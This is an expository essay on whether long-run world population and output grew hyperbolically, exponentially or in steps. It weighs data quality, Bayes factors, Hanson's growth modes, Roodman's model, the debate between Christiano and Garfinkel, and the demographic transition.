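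Later figures have better foundations, but the many published series rely on mostly the same sources. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reports that Kremer relied mainly on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones relied heavily on estimates made decades earlier. For the time before 10,000 BCE, they reasoned partly from the density of present-day gorilla populations, and they joked that on rare occasions they had pulled figures out of the sky. HYDE, a database of global historical information, has much the same premodern figures as the *Atlas*, and the economist Angus Maddison drew on the *Atlas* for the centuries before 1500.

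Agreement among these series is therefore weak evidence. If one series favours a growth model by 2 to 1 and four others were copied from it, all five together still favour that model by 2 to 1. Someone who treated them as independent would multiply the five factors and get 32 to 1.

### Figures that already contain a growth model

A worse problem is circularity. Where the records ran out, compilers had to assume how populations grow, and those assumptions are now in the data. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben said he collected published figures for each country, drew a curve through them and extended it into the past. McEvedy and Jones defended their figure for 1 CE partly by saying that it fitted an exponentially rising curve. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) objects that numbers chosen this way can't serve as evidence of how population grew.

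The evidence to use in Bayes' rule is the estimate that a scholar wrote down. The Bayes factor is the probability of the scholar writing that estimate if growth was hyperbolic, divided by the probability if growth was exponential. A scholar who reads the estimate off a favourite curve would write the same number in either case, so the Bayes factor is 1 and the prior odds don't change. Fitting a curve to such estimates recovers the scholar's prior, possibly with a small standard error that makes it look like a finding from the data.

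*The lost millennium*, an essay on an online forum, lists HYDE's average growth rates for each millennium. They start at 0.024% a year after 10,000 BCE and rise at every step, reaching 0.049% in the third millennium BCE. Such a smooth rise over eight thousand years probably comes more from a rule for filling gaps than from evidence. After a dip, the rate reaches 0.075% in the last millennium BCE and then drops to 0.033% between 1 and 1000 CE.

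That drop is harder to dismiss. One commenter called the essay's reading of it circular, arguing that compilers added a decline to the figures because they cared about the fall of Rome. The author replied that compilers also use archaeological finds, crop yields and surviving records, and put the chance of a real slowdown at 80 to 90%. But the author accepts that most published series for India are smooth extrapolations.

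GWP series involve a further assumption. As the economist Robin Hanson (2000) explains, Brad De Long found a straight-line relation between world population growth and income per person from roughly 1850 to 1950, then used it to estimate incomes for earlier times. Any acceleration in the population figures therefore also raises income in his series, whether or not people became richer.

### Charcoal, genes and censuses

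An independent test needs evidence that doesn't depend on a compiler's assumptions about growth. Archaeologists can get some from radiocarbon dating. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of dates from each century roughly shows how a population changed.

Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, analysed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Other researchers had found similar rates on other continents, and European societies adopting farming grew no faster than American foragers. At 0.041% a year, a population becomes about 18 times as large in 7,000 years. If the growth rate depended on the population's own size, with a B of 0.55,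 it should have risen about fivefold over that period. Zahid and colleagues instead saw long-term exponential growth, with large ups and downs lasting a few centuries.

This looks like good evidence for exponential growth, but it depends on several corrections. Old material decays, so Zahid and colleagues adjusted the counts with a formula for the expected loss. By that formula, the adjustment lowers the annual growth rate by about 0.009 percentage points at the start of the period and 0.017 points at the end, so it removes some of the acceleration in the raw counts. They report that their results aren't sensitive to the adjustment. Converting radiocarbon measurements into calendar years also creates false spikes.

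A harder problem is that people may leave more or less datable material when their way of life changes. For this reason, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment on Garfinkel's post, doubts that radiocarbon counts can track a change in growth when people take up farming. Zahid and colleagues note that published estimates of world population, made without radiocarbon, give a similar growth rate. But those estimates come from the researchers who compile HYDE, so the agreement is a weak check.

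Garfinkel looked at radiocarbon graphs for several regions and saw a different pattern, in which most showed large, concentrated bursts of growth and many then levelled off or declined. He relied on published graphs, did no statistical analysis of his own, and expected a more rigorous study by Alex Lintz to supersede his account. Lintz does not appear to have published that study.

Roe and Hinz (2024) write in *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record* that nobody yet understands whether boom and bust was intrinsic to early farming or depended on other things. If boom and bust was common, the growth rate over any one millennium depends heavily on when the millennium starts.

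Genetic evidence is even less useful. Geneticists can date mutations in living people to infer the size of earlier populations, but they estimate effective population size, a measure related to genetic diversity. For humans it is around 10,000, and it can fall while the number of people rises. A commenter gave Garfinkel the example of a tribe with better farming that wipes out and replaces a distant one. The total population may grow quickly, but much genetic diversity disappears. Garfinkel had hoped to use changes in effective size as a rough guide to changes in total population, but accepted that he probably couldn't. The genetic studies also disagree with one another. Newberry cites one in which farming made population growth five times as fast, while Zahid and colleagues cite others in which the expansion began before farming.

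China has the best written records. Deng (2003), in *Fact or Fiction?*, counts 104 official censuses between 2 and 1911 CE. But in 1960 the demographer John Durand left out about 70% of the official figures, which gave a smoother curve, and later scholars followed his example. Modern estimates for the years after 1350 differ from the official record by up to 200 million people. Deng calls McEvedy and Jones's figures for China arbitrary guesswork and notes that their curves for every major region have the same smooth shape.

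Deng thinks the censuses deserve more trust, because villages kept registers for taxation and officials cross-checked them. He admits that some are inconsistent, especially between about 1650 and 1750. Whichever side is right, smoothing the data removes the fluctuations that a model like Roodman's uses to estimate how random growth is, so the fitted model will understate the uncertainty about the past.

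### What the figures up to 1700 can show

Garfinkel also tested the population series directly, despite his doubts about it. He fitted

growth rate = a · P^B

where P is population and a is a constant, to the data from 10,000 BCE to 1700. He stopped there because a single lasting jump in growth would also produce a positive B. For example, a population that doesn't grow at all before 1700 and grows by 2% a year afterwards gives a B significantly above zero, although its growth never depended on its size.

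His estimate of B had a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so the data don't rule out either exponential growth (B = 0) or hyperbolic growth (B > 0).

We can turn this into a Bayes factor by treating the interval as a 95% range from a normal distribution. Its centre is then 0.15 and its standard error is 0.35/1.96, or about 0.18. If we set the probability of the data at the best-fitting B to 1, their relative probability at any other B is

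exp(−(B − 0.15)² / (2 × 0.18²))

At B = 0 this is 0.70. For a hyperbolic model with a uniform prior on B from 0 to 1, the average is 0.36, because that range includes many values that fit badly. The data therefore favour exponential growth by 0.70/0.36, or about 2 to 1.

Other versions of the hyperbolic model do better or worse. The last column of the table doubles the standard error, as a rough allowance for poor data.

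| Hyperbolic model | Odds from the data for B = 0 | With twice the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| B spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 | 1.0 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| B spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| B exactly 0.55 | 8.6 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| B spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 31 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| B exactly 1 | about 58,000 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

A factor of 2 in favour of exponential growth is too small to settle the question. Someone who starts with even odds ends up giving exponential growth a two-thirds chance. Someone who starts at 4 to 1 for the hyperbola still favours it by 2 to 1, and someone who starts at 10 to 1 against the hyperbola ends at 20 to 1 against. So whether someone concludes that B is above zero depends largely on their prior. The data are much more informative about Kremer's B of 1, at least if we assume they are accurate.

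Christiano objected to the method. A regression on growth rates from one date to the next is very sensitive to noise, he argued, and it is better to compare growth over long, widely separated periods. Suppose that population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE. If it had grown at the same rate for the 10,000 years before that, the total increase over those years would have been

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold

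Kremer's table has about 170 million people in 1 CE. If the growth rate had been constant, there would have been only about 13,000 people in the world in 10,000 BCE, when humans already lived on every continent except Antarctica. No one thinks the early figures are uncertain enough to allow a population that small, so on these numbers growth must have sped up.

But Christiano also saw how fragile the argument is. If population only doubled between 1 and 1500 CE, the same calculation gives

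2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100-fold

which would mean about 1.7 million people in 10,000 BCE. Kremer's figure is 4 million, and an error of that size is easy to believe.

An error in the population figure for 1 CE shifts the growth rates before and after that date in opposite directions. In Kremer's table, population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, when it reached 425 million. If the true figure for 1 CE were 50% higher, at 255 million, the earlier rate would be 0.042% and the later rate 0.034%, so growth would have slowed instead of accelerating. A figure about 36% higher would make the two rates equal. Book and Sword reports that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus, which rest on surviving census figures, differ by a factor of three.

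Christiano accepted that noise of this size removes most of what we knew about acceleration between 10,000 BCE and 1500. He added that throwing out the figures also removes evidence against the hyperbola, because they show slower growth in the first millennium than a hyperbola predicts. He therefore mostly went back to his prior, which favoured continuous acceleration. Garfinkel started from a different prior and interpreted the same poor data differently. *A note on historical economic growth*, on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, calls the record a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit to accelerating growth. It argues that if better data ruined the fit, the theoretical case for explosive growth would survive but be somewhat weaker.

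### Weighting by years or by doublings

Even if the population figures were perfect, we would still have to decide how much weight to give each period. An ordinary regression gives every row of the population table equal weight, whether it covers 50 years or 5,000. When Garfinkel weighted each row by its length, B was significantly above zero for most end dates, though still below 1. But this was mostly due to the row for 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, B was again not significantly above zero until the end date reached about the Industrial Revolution.

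That row covers 43% of the years up to 1700 and depends on two of the least reliable figures in the table. According to Kremer, population grew by a quarter in those 5,000 years, but HYDE's growth rates imply that it more than quadrupled. Weighting by years therefore gives the most influence to the period we know least about.

The alternative is to weight each period by how many times the population doubled. On Kremer's figures, the 10,000 years before 1 CE make up 83% of the time since 10,000 BCE but only 49% of the doublings. The years since 1960 make up about 0.5% of the time and 13% of the doublings. Christiano reasons this way when he treats the five centuries after 1500 as about as important as the whole period from 10,000 BCE to 1500.

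The right unit depends on what causes growth to speed up. If larger populations and economies generate the ideas that raise the growth rate, the chance of an acceleration should depend on how much they have grown, and doublings are the natural unit. The hyperbolic equation implies this, since the date doesn't appear in it. If accelerations come from outside events, such as a change in climate, one is as likely in a thousand years of slow growth as in a thousand years of fast growth, and years are the natural unit. So the choice of unit is part of the causal prior, and people can make it without noticing.

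A simple calculation shows how much difference it makes. Suppose that noticeable accelerations arrive at random, on average either once per doubling or once every 2,000 years. If we expect n of them in some period, the chance of seeing none is e^(−n). The table applies this to three periods in which growth did not speed up. (For the oldest, it takes Kremer's figures at face value.)

| Period without acceleration | Doublings | Chance if once per doubling | Chance if once per 2,000 years |
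|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.3 | 73% | 8% |
| Population, 1968–2025 | 1.2 | 30% | 97% |
| GWP, 1960–2019 | about 3 | 5% | 97% |

If we weight the data by years, the early stagnation should surprise us and the recent slowdown should not. Weighting by doublings instead makes the 5,000 early years count as less than one observation, while the six recent decades of GWP favour a model with no further acceleration by about 20 to 1.

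AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* fits De Long's series with an exponent equivalent to a B of 0.5 to 0.75, and finds that growth fell well behind this trend during the twentieth century. Over the last 50 years, the growth rate fell rather than just levelling off.

If defenders of the hyperbola count by doublings, they can discount the long, slow millennia before 1 CE, but they must also take the recent slowdown seriously, whatever its cause. They can't blame bad data, because the recent figures are by far the best in the series. Christiano partly accepts this. He says the slowdown is unlikely under a model of continuous acceleration, and thinks decades of stagnation should raise our estimate of the chance that stagnation will continue. He still considers an eventual return to acceleration the most likely single outcome.

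The 20 to 1 ratio is probably too high, because it is calculated as if the three doublings of GWP were independent. Christiano points out that one stagnant doubling makes another more likely, which Roodman's model does not account for. If the three doublings are only as informative as one independent doubling, the chance of seeing no acceleration rises from 5% to 37%, and the evidence against the hyperbola falls to less than 3 to 1.

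## One accelerating process or several step changes

Roodman's test rejected an exponential with the same average growth rate for foraging and industrial societies. A step-change model is harder to reject because it allows growth to jump to a higher rate between eras while staying roughly steady within each one. Most people learn history this way, with an agricultural revolution and an industrial one. Step-change and hyperbolic models both give slow growth long ago and fast growth today, so the choice between them depends heavily on what someone believes caused growth to speed up.

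### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known model with steps comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, writes world output as a sum of exponentials:

Y(t) = a1·e^(g1·t) + a2·e^(g2·t) + …

Each term stands for a way of making a living, which Hanson calls a growth mode, with its own size a and growth rate g. Total output grows at the average of these rates, weighted by each mode's share of output. A fast mode therefore barely affects total growth while it is small, but eventually dominates it. For example, if an old mode doubles every 1,000 years and a new one that doubles every 10 years starts at a thousandth of output, total growth is 0.08% a year at first, about 3.5% after a century and 6.9% after 150 years, although neither mode's growth rate changes.

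In the May 2000 version of the paper, Hanson took De Long's output series and replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates, which draw on genetic evidence and start with about 10,000 people two million years ago. This gave him 54 data points. He chose the sizes and rates that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. Four terms fitted with an average error of 1.8%, and three did visibly worse. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and became infinite in 2004.

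One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious way of life. Hanson thinks it is there only because industry took over more slowly than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried a second version with three terms, joining each mode x to the next mode y by

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

This is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula from economics. When a = 1, it is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, as when two modes compete for the same land, and a value near zero makes it very gradual, as when each mode helps the other.

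| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Dominant from | Doubling time (CES) | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unclear | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The CES version fits slightly better with the same number of parameters, and Hanson prefers it. But a doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never come near. The formula still fits the data because it makes the switch to industry extremely slow (a is 0.094). On these estimates, the weight of the industrial mode in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% between about 1806 and 2234, and a step that slow is hard to distinguish from a gradual rise.

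### The next mode

Hanson projects a further growth mode by assuming that the size of each speed-up is drawn at random from the same distribution. In the CES version, growth became about 250 times as fast with farming, then about 140 times as fast again with industry. He adds a third case, in which foraging populations grew 150 times as fast as the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. If the next speed-up resembles one of these three, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

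This estimate rests on too few cases for its precision to mean much, though Hanson calls it remarkably precise. A standard 95% prediction interval based on all three cases runs from about three days to eight weeks. If we leave out brains, which aren't an economy, the interval widens to between under an hour and about 12 years, so the next mode could even be slower than the industrial one, which has a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson's own figure also changed as he revised the model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, from June 1998, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years, while the abstract of his December 2000 version gives one measured in days.

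The predicted date of the next growth mode depends on what is assumed to stay constant between modes. If the industrial term in the CES version doubles as many times as the farming, foraging or brain term did, the next mode arrives in 2067, 2075 or 2120, respectively. If total output has to grow by as much as it did under farming or foraging, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, respectively.

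Hanson also refitted both versions to the data up to 1900 and projected output for 2000. The sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase and the CES version a 22-fold increase, while the actual increase was 37-fold. This result favors the sum, though Hanson already knew from the full series that it needed four terms.

Hanson later tested his model differently in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Some archaeologists had described a sudden creative explosion about 50,000 years ago. In Hanson's model, growth instead sped up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was well established 5,000 years ago. He cites finds that favour gradual change, including stone-tipped spears from South Africa 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. These finds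 count against a creative explosion, but a hyperbola predicts a long, gradual approach to farming at least as strongly as his model does. The finds also fit poorly with Hanson's CES estimates, in which farming took over within about 2,400 years.

### Steps that add up to a singularity

A series of step changes can still produce a finite-time singularity. Suppose each growth mode lasts for nine doublings and the next one is 150 times as fast. A mode that doubles every two weeks lasts 18 weeks. Its successor doubles every 2.2 hours and lasts about 20 hours, and the one after that lasts 8 minutes. The infinitely many modes after the 18-week one fit into less than 21 hours, so output becomes infinite on a definite date, as in Ord's theorem about shortening loops.

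The computer scientist Hal Finney made this point in a 1999 mailing-list exchange with Hanson, and Roodman repeats it. Hanson considers an endless series of modes unreasonable and finds a single further mode more plausible. He expects growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next mode.

The growth rate also rises with output at much the same average rate in the sum of four exponentials as in the hyperbola. In the sum of exponentials, output doubled about 26 times between 2 million BCE and 2000, while the growth rate doubled about 14 times. A hyperbola with the same totals has a B of 0.54, almost exactly Roodman's estimate. Ending the count in 1903, when the industrial term became dominant, gives 0.72. The two models therefore differ mainly between those endpoints, during the long farming era, for which the data are poor.

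### The penalty for extra parameters

Hanson's fits have an advantage over his hyperbola because they have more adjustable parameters. Bayes' rule corrects for this by averaging over parameter values, as described earlier, so a model gains less support from fitting the actual history if it could also have fitted many others.

Take a step model with three more parameters than its rival: the date of a change, its size and how gradual it is. Suppose that each could have had ten values that the data can tell apart, all equally likely beforehand. This makes 1,000 combinations. If only one of them fits, the average is a thousandth of the best fit. The step model's best fit must then make the data about 1,000 times as probable as the simpler model does, just to break even. (A normally distributed estimate 3.7 standard errors from a rival's value gives a factor of that size.)

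Paul Christiano used this argument against three exponentials in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. Even if someone gives the two families of models equal prior probability, he wrote, each particular set of three exponentials must get less than each particular version of a simpler model, because the three-exponential family's probability is divided among more members.

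Both versions of Hanson's step model have eight parameters, while a hyperbola with a free exponent has three. If each extra parameter carries a tenfold penalty, the step model must make the data 100,000 times more likely than the hyperbola does. Its errors are about 5.6 times smaller, and if the errors were independent and normally distributed, each data point would multiply its likelihood advantage by about that factor. Seven independent points would then be enough to offset the penalty, and Hanson has 54 points.

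The series may not contain even seven independent pieces of information about the shape of growth. The errors in Hanson's fit come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years, and compilers filled many gaps in the data by assumption. Hanson also fitted the hyperbola as a function of date, so any shock with lasting effects counts as an error at every later date. A fair comparison would treat random shocks the same way in both models. Christiano expects that Roodman's model would then fit Chinese population data better, even with fewer parameters, but this is a guess.

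Causal knowledge can reduce the penalty. Suppose evidence on wages and fuel rules out all but two of the ten possible dates for the change, and evidence on energy use rules out all but three of the ten possible sizes. If nothing is known about how gradual the change was, all ten possibilities for that remain, so there are 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations and the model has to fit only 60 times better. An account that fixed the date, size and gradualness in advance would have no penalty.

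Such evidence is hard to separate from the growth record. Everyone who explains the Industrial Revolution already knows when output took off, so an explanation that points to the late eighteenth century may only reflect that knowledge. Christiano objected that people take three exponentials seriously only because of a folk sense that the revolutions were sudden. He argued that Garfinkel couldn't rely on this folklore while rejecting population figures as guesswork. Garfinkel thought the objection was fair, but replied that historians use much more than estimates of world output. He admitted that their evidence is far from great and that they disagree on many points.

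### Different causes in different eras

Garfinkel mostly bases his prior on how differently foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow. For much of the foraging era, human evolution may have been the main source of growth. Farming populations grew by clearing land, spreading better crops, keeping draught animals and improving their methods through practice. Almost all their energy came from plants, which people and animals ate or people burned. Industrial societies have fossil fuels, organised research, mass education and modern finance. He finds it hard to believe that one equation with fixed parameters describes growth in all three.

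He therefore leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which some barrier fell or some new feedback began around the time of the Industrial Revolution. He reports that prominent economic historians generally agree, and summarises Robert Allen's account from memory as an example. In Allen's account, expanding trade, especially in textiles, made England rich and pushed up wages. High wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and England had exceptionally cheap coal to run them. Work in trade and manufacturing spread literacy and numeracy. These conditions made it profitable to develop steam power and later to do systematic research, after which growth sustained itself and spread to other countries.

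An account like this can narrow the range of a model's parameters. It predicts where the change should begin, and historians can check it against wages and fuel prices, which don't come from the GWP series. According to Garfinkel, a few other countries had similarly high wages at other times but lacked the cheap energy. The account is less specific about the date, and it doesn't predict whether growth should become five times as fast or fifty.

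Coal also explains only part of the acceleration. Garfinkel accepts that it mattered little before the nineteenth century, and growth had already risen between 1500 and 1800. He attributes that earlier rise largely to trade and to American crops such as maize and potatoes. Christiano replied that if a great acceleration came before the supposed tipping point, that acceleration is mostly what he wants to understand and forecast.

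Christiano's main objection is to the length of Garfinkel's list. If seven things raise the growth rate and each changes at its own time, growth speeds up gradually, as in the smooth model. A step change requires something that makes them change together. Christiano sees one good candidate, the move from foraging to farming. The amount of food people find stays roughly constant while the amount they produce keeps growing, so total growth should pick up when produced food overtakes found food. For the last 10,000 years, he thinks people have too many explanations of this kind rather than a compelling one.

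A calculation supports him. If six independent causes each double the growth rate at a random date within 3,000 years, the rate doubles every 500 years on average, which is a fairly steady acceleration. The chance that all six doublings fall within the same 200 years is about 1 in 130,000.

Garfinkel replied that the causes need not be independent. Economic historians often describe a chain reaction. In Allen's story, for example, trade raises wages, higher wages make machines worth using, and machines make education more valuable. Garfinkel added that we can believe several things changed within the same few centuries without knowing why, and that most historians do believe it. Both replies seem right. Independent changes would be very unlikely to coincide, which now helps his case, because a real cluster would be strong evidence that something linked them. But Garfinkel doesn't find any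 of the proposed chains fully satisfying. Christiano answered that an unexplained cluster can't support a prior for steps, since whether the changes came together is what is in dispute.

Garfinkel also argues from geography. Most of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with something like 30 times as many people and comparable technology, made little technical progress in the same period. This doesn't contradict Kremer's model, which covers the whole connected world, but it suggests that something other than the number of inventors controlled growth. North and South Korea suggest the same, since Garfinkel puts the South's growth rate at perhaps ten times the North's for much of their history. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth down for decades, and similar barriers might once have existed everywhere.

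Another commenter argued that if the hyperbola made the Industrial Revolution inevitable, the large literature on why it began in Europe would have almost nothing to explain. A random version of the hyperbola avoids this problem. Garfinkel recalled that growth takes off before 1 CE in about a quarter of Roodman's simulated histories, and Christiano guessed that the model, started in 1000 CE, would leave the date of the takeoff uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years. If the Americas had not existed, a delay of several centuries would have been well within that range.

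### Concrete stories and simple equations

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found the argument from fewer parameters only mildly convincing. He thought that what we know about similar systems should easily outweigh a difference in complexity. When he tried to work out what had happened, he came up with plausible stories about particular changes, and these suggested sudden shifts. The case for smooth growth seemed vaguer to him because it relied on abstractions such as "knowledge" and "capital". He asked for a concrete account of how people who talk and work together over a few generations produce continuous growth.

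Christiano pointed to the ordinary history of industries, in which people learn by doing, talk to each other and improve on the methods they inherited. He said that semiconductors, batteries and farm yields have all improved fairly continuously for decades. Habryka thought that most industries instead rise quickly, then plateau and often decline. If a few of these S-shaped curves are far larger than the rest, the total across industries will also rise in a few big steps.

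The economic historian Anton Howes wrote that each invention gives a limited boost. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a great deal and the last gain little, and eventually every farm has one. In his account, a series of such boosts looks like exponential growth. Each boost's effect on the whole economy also depends on the size of the sector, so a brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed an economy that was mostly farming.

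Steps in one industry are therefore compatible with smooth growth overall if there are many of them and none dominates. Habryka's argument requires the steps to be very unequal in size, and a vivid story about one invention doesn't show that they are. Stories are also a biased sample, because it is easier to tell one about the steam engine than about thousands of small improvements to drains and looms, whichever contributed more. Christiano suspects that the agricultural revolution looks simple only because it was so long ago that we ignore almost all the details.

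He also warned that steps are easy to find in data that have none. He had fitted curves to simulated growth from smooth random models, and found that two unrelated exponentials spliced together often matched well. Someone who can place the join anywhere will usually find a place where the curves fit. With ten independent places to look, each with a 5% chance of showing a spurious jump, the chance of finding at least one is 40%. Christiano noted that the supposed turning point in Garfinkel's radiocarbon graphs falls at a different time in each region and doesn't coincide with any single event. Garfinkel replied that it usually marks the start of intensive farming in that region, but he wasn't sure that researchers define intensive farming independently of the growth it is meant to explain.

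Garfinkel, however, has a more general reason to distrust the hyperbola. When a quantity has recently started growing much faster, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits acceptably. He expects that in most such cases the quantity has just moved from one regime to another, and that extending the hyperbola would give bad forecasts. This is a sensible outside view, though he doesn't count cases to support it.

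Roodman finds episodic growth quite plausible, and his own model fit the surge after 1820 poorly. But he raised a theoretical difficulty in his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, where he wrote that he had seen no compact set of differential equations whose solutions grow in episodes. Differential equations describe how the present state of the world affects what happens next, whereas Hanson's sum is a function of the date.

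Roodman points out that Hanson's sum follows from a system in which every sector grows at its own constant rate. But such a system requires every sector to have existed from the beginning. Extrapolating the farming term back to 2 million BCE gives less than 10^-690 of one person's output, so farming must have started later, and the sum doesn't explain when or why.

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In a variant, larger economies make more attempts to find a new mode. In both versions growth depends on scale, as it does in the feedback between population and ideas, but the effect comes in discrete steps. Neither version removes the parameter penalty, because a modeler still has to specify the thresholds or each attempt's chance of success.

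Garfinkel pointed out that economists have formal models of a single transition, and Roodman's paper lists about a dozen, most with two methods of production. In a simplified example, farming always pays a subsistence income, while a factory method that needs no land improves by 1% a year but at first pays only a twentieth as much. Nobody uses the factory method for 300 years. Then it overtakes farming, people switch, and income growth jumps from zero to 1% a year, even though technology improved at the same rate throughout.

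Models like this resolve Roodman's complaint for one step but not for a series of steps. They also make a step in the data weaker evidence of a change in the underlying process, since the model's rules don't change in year 300. Similarly, Roodman's own four-input simulation barely changes for thousands of years before it explodes.

### Where the forecasts differ

The next table compares three models for the 2010s, when output actually grew by 3.6% a year. The growth rates for Hanson's versions follow from his fitted values.

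| Model | Growth in the 2010s | Later growth |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's hyperbola | 6.0% | infinite in 2047 (median) |
| Hanson's CES version | 5.5% | 8% by 2100, or a new mode in 2067, 2075 or 2120 |
| Hanson's sum of four | 4.7% | steady until a new mode, perhaps in 2032, 2066 or 2162 |

All three are too high. Christiano noted that the recent slowdown is unexpected under Hanson's model as well as under the hyperbola, and the table supports this. Slow growth since the 1970s is better evidence for a looser version of the step view, in which the growth rate within an era can vary below some ceiling. Garfinkel thinks this is the most likely alternative to the hyperbola, but it fits the data easily because it predicts little.

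The views agree more about the century as a whole. Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve both imply that growth will accelerate dramatically in the twenty-first century and reach fundamental limits not long afterwards, though under Hanson's modes it could reach them as late as the twenty-second. He concedes that there is little reason to expect a series of modes to follow a regular pattern, so he regards Hanson's projection as a reasonable best guess. Garfinkel doubts the hyperbola but still thinks that someone reasoning from history alone should put the chance of another jump above 50%, given the two past jumps.

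The two views differ on whether growth could settle down permanently. In Roodman's fitted model, output is almost certain to explode eventually. If growth instead rose in steps, the last step may already have happened. One commenter suggested that the number of transformative inventions is finite and that we found most of them in the past 200 years, in which case growth will fade towards zero. Roodman himself puts significant weight on the step changes being over. Christiano thinks history alone supports only a "maybe, maybe not" about a coming acceleration, and that adding revolutions of unknown date and size to the model doesn't change this.

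The amount of warning would also differ. If growth follows a hyperbola with a B of 0.55 from its actual rate of 3.6% in 2019, the growth rate reaches 7.2% around 2044 and 14.4% around 2057, which would give decades of warning. In Hanson's illustration of a new mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

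## When a causal link breaks

A hyperbola fitted to past growth gives a date when the trend would reach infinity, but it doesn't show what might end the pattern sooner. A causal model lists the links that produce the pattern, so its users know what to watch. In the loop between population and ideas, ideas raise output, output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. If any of these links fails, growth should stop accelerating, even if the curve fitted past data well.

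The link from output to population broke in developed countries. In his 2021 Open Philanthropy report on whether world output could start growing by more than 30% a year, Tom Davidson uses this break to explain both the long acceleration of growth and the steadier growth that followed. He argues that until the late nineteenth century, people, machines and technology all increased when output did. Since about 1880, in what is called the demographic transition, fertility in developed countries has fallen although incomes have risen, so extra output there has made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous.

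### What remains without extra people

Machines and technology still respond to output after the transition. Whether they can accelerate growth without extra people depends on returns to scale. Growth speeds up if doubling every input that responds to output more than doubles output. If output less than doubles, growth slows unless an outside factor, such as a growing population, sustains it.

Suppose that the inputs other than technology have a combined share of α, and that society spends a fixed share of output on research. In Jones's equation for ideas, with λ = 1, doubling all the research ever done multiplies technology by 2^(1/β). Doubling everything that responds to output then multiplies output by

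2^(α + 1/β)

The table uses Roodman's example, with shares of 0.3 each for capital, skills and population and 0.1 for natural resources. Growth accelerates wherever the figure is above 2.

| Inputs that respond to output, besides technology | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, skills and population | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Capital and skills | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Capital only | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

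At Roodman's β of 4.0, removing population ends the acceleration, as it did in the two-input model. In Davidson's account, the leading economies then settled into a balance in which a growing number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Davidson considers a rival explanation, that research became much harder in the twentieth century, but thinks this was probably not the main cause. He reports that in various growth models, growth would have kept accelerating despite harder research if population had still responded to output, and the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if research had been much easier.

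The first claim agrees with the top row of the table. The second depends on whether skills respond to output. If only capital responds, the transition ends the acceleration for any β above about 1.4, but if skills respond too, it does so only for β above 2.5. The top row also assumes that natural resources have a share of only 0.1. With a share of one-third and a β of 4, the figure is 1.9, so research getting harder could have stopped the acceleration without a change in family size. Davidson accepts that it is reasonable to be unsure why the acceleration ended.

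### Prediction or repair

A defender of a failed forecast can always add a cause that explains the failure. The models that combine the loop with falling fertility date from 1988 or later. World population growth had by then been slowing for about 20 years, and the economists who built the models knew this.

In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with it in rich ones. As population grows, technology improves faster, until it outpaces people's ability to multiply. Income per person then rises above subsistence, and once it is high enough, families have fewer children, which breaks the loop. In Ronald Lee's model, Roodman explains, technological advance itself slows population growth. The economists Oded Galor and David Weil proposed in 2000 that faster technical change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children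 and school them for longer. Roodman calls their theory perhaps the most comprehensive, because it can explain the long era of subsistence incomes, the Industrial Revolution and the fall in fertility.

Unlike a fitted curve, these models imply that the population hyperbola must end. But the fall in fertility that ends it doesn't follow from the argument about ideas. Economists added it to the models because they had observed it. If rich people had wanted larger families instead, the loop would have kept going until it reached a biological limit.

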